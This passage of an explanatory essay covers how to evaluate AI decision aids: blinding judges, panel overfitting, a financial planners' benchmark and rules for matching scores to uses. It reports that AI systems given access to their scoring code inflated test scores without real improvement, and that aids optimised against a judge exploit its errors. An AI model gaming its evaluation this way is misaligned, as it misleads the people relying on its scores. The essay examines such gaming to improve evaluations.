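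If a developer updates a model judge halfway through a trial, scores from before and after the update may not be comparable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an audit in which Yang and colleagues found that newer and older versions of a model judge were not interchangeable. The researcher should use one fixed version or rescore every page with the new one.

Another mistake is to let judges find out who used the aid. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of what happens when people in a trial know who received the treatment. The most relevant of these compared blinded and unblinded assessments of subjective outcomes within the same trials. Unblinded assessors reported benefits 0.2 standard deviations larger (95% interval 0.1 to 0.4). Comparisons between separate trials are less certain, because unblinded trials may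 also differ in other ways.

A bias of 0.2 would be half the size of the effect in the earlier calculation, and a larger trial would make the problem worse. A useless aid would appear significantly better about 29% of the time with 100 people per group and about 77% of the time with 363 per group, because the larger trial would measure the judges' bias more precisely.

Harvey and colleagues had good reason to worry about this in their trial, which compared usual care with and without 12 extra hours of training a week. Most of the assessors were physiotherapists. Of the 18 assessors who answered a survey, 14 predicted that the extra training would improve patients' movement scores, but it didn't. After each assessment, the assessors had to say whether they had learned the patient's group and, if not, to guess it. An assessor could have worked out the group just from seeing an exercise sheet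 beside the bed.

Trials don't always explain how they kept assessors blind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials. All 18 that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding, but five did not describe their method. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question about how researchers checked that blinding worked.

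In the job-and-parent trial, judges could recognize an aided participant by a phrase that sounds like a chatbot. Removing names wouldn't hide writing style, as *K-Bench* (2026) points out about blinded model judges. After judges score each page, the researcher can ask them to guess the participant's group and explain the guess. Correct guesses alone don't prove that blinding failed, because judges who expect the aid to work will guess "aided" for the better pages, and if the aid does work they will often be right. An explanation such as "it reads like a chatbot" is stronger evidence that blinding failed than "she considered more options".

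It is also a mistake to train the aid on ratings from the panel that will later test it. The aid will learn that panel's particular tastes, and the developer won't be able to tell from the test whether it has really improved. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), AI systems wrote signal-processing programs with or without access to the code that scored them. Access raised scores on the original test by 0.093 on average, but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signals. On a different task, where the test measured exactly what the program was supposed to achieve, access changed the score by less than 1%. Ratings of a personal decision are more like the signal-processing test, because they are only a stand-in for what the researcher cares about.

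Picking the version of an aid with the best test score causes a milder form of the problem, because the winner is usually a good version whose score was also raised by luck. In simulations in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), this inflated the winner's score by 1.5 percentage points with 3 versions to choose from and by 4.0 points with 50. Scoring the winner on items that weren't used to pick it kept the error within 0.4 points.

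Testing on new pages corrects for luck but not for a judge's mistakes. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that when a model judge is wrong about a task, a system optimised against it reproduces the error while still getting excellent scores. A panel offers some protection if its members make different mistakes. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the members may share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases, and that repeated optimisation can expose these weaknesses. The danger depends on how hard the developer optimises. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* detected no moderate or large gains specific to one judge after six rounds.

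The final test therefore needs both new pages and new judges. But new judges from the same population won't reveal a problem with values. An aid that has learned to please a panel where 60% side with Anna's camp will also please the next panel with the same majority.

### The financial planners' benchmark

Zhang and Abdullah (2026), in *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making*, compared participants' decisions with the option experts considered best, instead of having judges rate each decision. In their first experiment, 286 people in China decided how to invest 30,000 yuan after talking to a financial chatbot, which was more humanlike for some participants than for others. Three to five certified financial planners had separately worked out the best option for the investor in each scenario, without knowing what participants chose or which chatbot they used. Participants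 scored 100 if they chose the planners' option, and less the further their choice was from it.

Zhang and Abdullah report agreement of 0.84 to 0.91 on how to rank the options. This range covers both an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and Kendall's W, which measures how closely several rankings match on a scale from 0 to 1. They report the same range for the dietitians and electronics specialists who set benchmarks for two further experiments, on health products and smartphones.

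These figures are high, but they only measure how well the planners agreed when ranking options for an investor whose goals and limits were already fixed. The planners didn't read anyone's reasons, and the study doesn't show that they would have agreed about whether a particular participant decided well.

The figures also depend on which form of each statistic is reported. If 0.84 is the ICC for the average of five planners, one planner's reliability is only about 0.51. Kendall's W also tends to be high in small panels. Three planners who ranked the options at random would get a W of about 0.33 on average, and a W of 0.84 from three planners means that any two of their rankings correlate at 0.76 on average.

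The benchmark used only the options on which the planners agreed. This is sensible, since a disputed option makes a poor standard, but it means the benchmark cannot test an aid on questions where planners disagree. A different small group of planners might also have agreed on other options, as the earlier survey of 129 advisers suggests.

Zhang and Abdullah defend the benchmark by arguing that these are constrained tasks with identifiable solutions. This is reasonable for their purpose. The benchmark can support a claim that one chatbot design brought people closer to these planners' choice than another did on these scenarios. It can't show that a participant who chose something safer made a mistake, because that person may have been less willing to take risks than the investor in the scenario. An aid trained to raise the score would learn to recommend the planners' choice to all users, however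 much risk they were willing to take.

The experiment does show why it is useful to measure decision quality separately from satisfaction. The correlation between participants' benchmark scores and their satisfaction was only 0.39. People who relied on the chatbot without much thought were considerably more satisfied, but their decisions were only slightly closer to the planners' choice. People who analysed its advice made slightly better choices by the planners' standard and were, if anything, a little less satisfied.

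No similar benchmark is possible for the payroll manager's decision. A panel could list her father's condition, her savings and her brother's absence, but to name a best option it would also have to decide how much to value time with her father.

### When agreement stays low

If judges still often disagree after getting better instructions and more facts, the researcher can ask a narrower question. *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, a trial in people with severe hip or knee arthritis, partly replaced judgment with a quiz. Patients answered five factual questions, such as how many of 100 people have less hip pain after a hip replacement, and counted as well informed if they scored above 60%. The payroll manager could take a similar quiz on how resigning would affect her pension.

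Narrow measures can detect an aid's effects. According to *The Meaning of Screening*, a 2024 review of 209 trials found that medical decision aids raised people's knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale. However, each kind of decision needs a new quiz or checklist. The main objection is that a well-informed person can still decide badly, so an aid could raise the score without improving the decision.

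Alternatively, the researcher can count only errors that nearly all judges recognise. One judge states the error in a sentence, such as "her savings would last one year, not three", and it counts if at least nine out of ten judges from both camps accept it. This keeps most disputes about values out of the score. Clear errors are fairly rare, however, so the trial needs many people. If 20% of unaided pages contain one and the aid halves that, the trial needs about 196 people per group. If the aid lowers the rate from 10% to 5%, it needs about 430. The main objection is that a decision without obvious errors may still be poor, and an aid could score perfectly by persuading everyone to choose the safest option. The judges may also all accept a false claim.

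Reporting the full distribution, or a separate result for each camp, preserves the disagreement. In the two-camp example, the report would give +0.8 for Anna's camp and −0.8 for Martin's. In machine learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. A wide range can be a sign that people disagree about the reply. In Gordon, Patel and colleagues' *Jury Learning* (2022), a developer decides how many seats each kind of rater gets on a jury, and the system predicts how each juror would vote. This doesn't settle whose values should count, but it makes the developer's choice visible.

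Reporting results separately for each group of judges requires enough judges in each group, and the researcher has to define the groups before seeing the scores. The main objection is that a developer has to decide whether to release the aid, and results of +0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other don't settle that decision.

The researcher can also match judges to the person's stated values. If the payroll manager wrote before the trial that family matters most to her, judges who share that view would rate her page. This follows her own standard more closely than a mixed panel does, and judges who understand her priorities may notice when her plan doesn't serve them. But the researcher needs a larger pool of judges, because each can rate only the pages of people who share their values, and must record each participant's values before the aid is used.

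*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) lists ways to collect that record, such as ranking what matters, dividing a budget of points and choosing between invented options. Its review of 33 articles found that exercises of this kind reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by 4 percentage points. If an aid lowered that share from 20% to 16%, a trial would need about 1,440 people per group to detect the improvement.

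The scoring rule also matters. The arthritis trial counted patients who were unsure what treatment they wanted as mismatched, so an aid that made an overconfident patient rightly less certain would have lowered the score. But the main objection to matching is that it protects a person's values from any criticism. If the payroll manager's sense of duty comes from years of pressure from her family, judges chosen because they share it are unlikely to object.

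Finally, the researcher can ask the participants themselves, perhaps a year later. They have to live with the decision, so they have at least as strong a claim as any panel to say whether it suited them. However, the researcher has to wait, and some participants drop out. Timing also affects the answers. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, a study of people who made decisions for intensive-care patients, notes that regret increased over time in other studies. The study's regret scale focuses more on the option chosen and its outcome than on how people decided.

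Luck influences these answers too, because people show outcome bias even about their own decisions, as Aiyer and colleagues note. But in a randomised trial, good and bad luck should be about equally common in both groups. A more serious objection is that the aid may change the standard people use to judge themselves, which researchers call response shift. Randomisation can't remove this effect, because it occurs only in the group given the aid. Asking participants to judge the decision against the values they wrote down beforehand may reduce it.

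People's impressions can also differ from other measures. Harvey and colleagues' patients often thought the extra training had helped them, although it had no effect on their movement scores. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which a values exercise made patients' choices fit their values better but didn't make them feel any clearer about those values.

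A count of widely recognised errors and a later survey of participants would work well together in the job-and-parent trial because they have different weaknesses. Flattering output from the aid can't lead judges to overlook an error, and participants can report a regret that no judge foresaw.

### From agreement to a permitted use

The researcher still has to decide what each score is good enough for. Published cut-offs are little help, since they conflict and, as *The reliability paradox* notes, none is definitive. A better approach is to work from the cause of the disagreement to the use, separately for each question on the form:

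1. Measure how far the judges agree before any discussion, and check whether a second panel gives similar average scores.
2. Find out whether the judges differ at random, in strictness, in what they assume or in their values, using repeat ratings and the other checks described earlier.
3. Correct any misunderstandings and missing facts, then measure again.
4. Test whether the score rises for the wrong reasons, for example with a foolish page that satisfies the rubric.
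5. Choose a use from the table.

| Result of the checks | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| Judges in all camps agree, a second panel confirms it, and outside evidence supports the score | Training target, with new judges for the final test |
| Judges differ mainly at random, and averaging makes the score reliable enough | Test score |
| Judges differ mainly in strictness | Test score, if every judge reads pages from both groups and there is no cut-off |
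| Judges differ in their values | Warning sign, with separate results for each camp |
| The cause is unknown, or a foolish page scores well | None until the researcher has fixed the problem |

Training requires the strongest evidence because it reinforces whatever raises the score, while a test score only has to be fair to both groups. A flaw that only 1% of replies exploit by chance may barely affect a test, but an aid in training can learn to exploit it every time. Guerdan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between using a model judge to filter individual replies and using it to estimate how common a problem is. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an estimate, but in filtering each one lets through a bad reply or blocks a good one.

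A warning sign can be even less accurate, because it only prompts somebody to read the pages, and a false alarm wastes a few hours of reading. If both groups of judges give lower scores after people use the aid, the developer should find out why before releasing it.

The question about factual mistakes is the most likely of those on the trial's form to become a training target. A developer could reasonably train an aid to point out that a user has miscounted her savings. The reasoning score could serve as a test score once enough judges read each page, and so could the fit score for participants who stated their values clearly beforehand. Answers to the question about whether a preference is worth having should serve only as a warning sign.

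An aid can change users' decisions on a question that divides people without changing the panel's average score. If scores rise by 0.8 in Anna's camp and fall by 0.8 in Martin's, the average of an evenly divided panel stays the same, even though a fifth of users now decide differently. The researcher should then check what those users wrote before the trial. If most of them had put family first, the aid may have helped them act on their own values. If most had put their careers first, the developer needs to find out what the aid told them.
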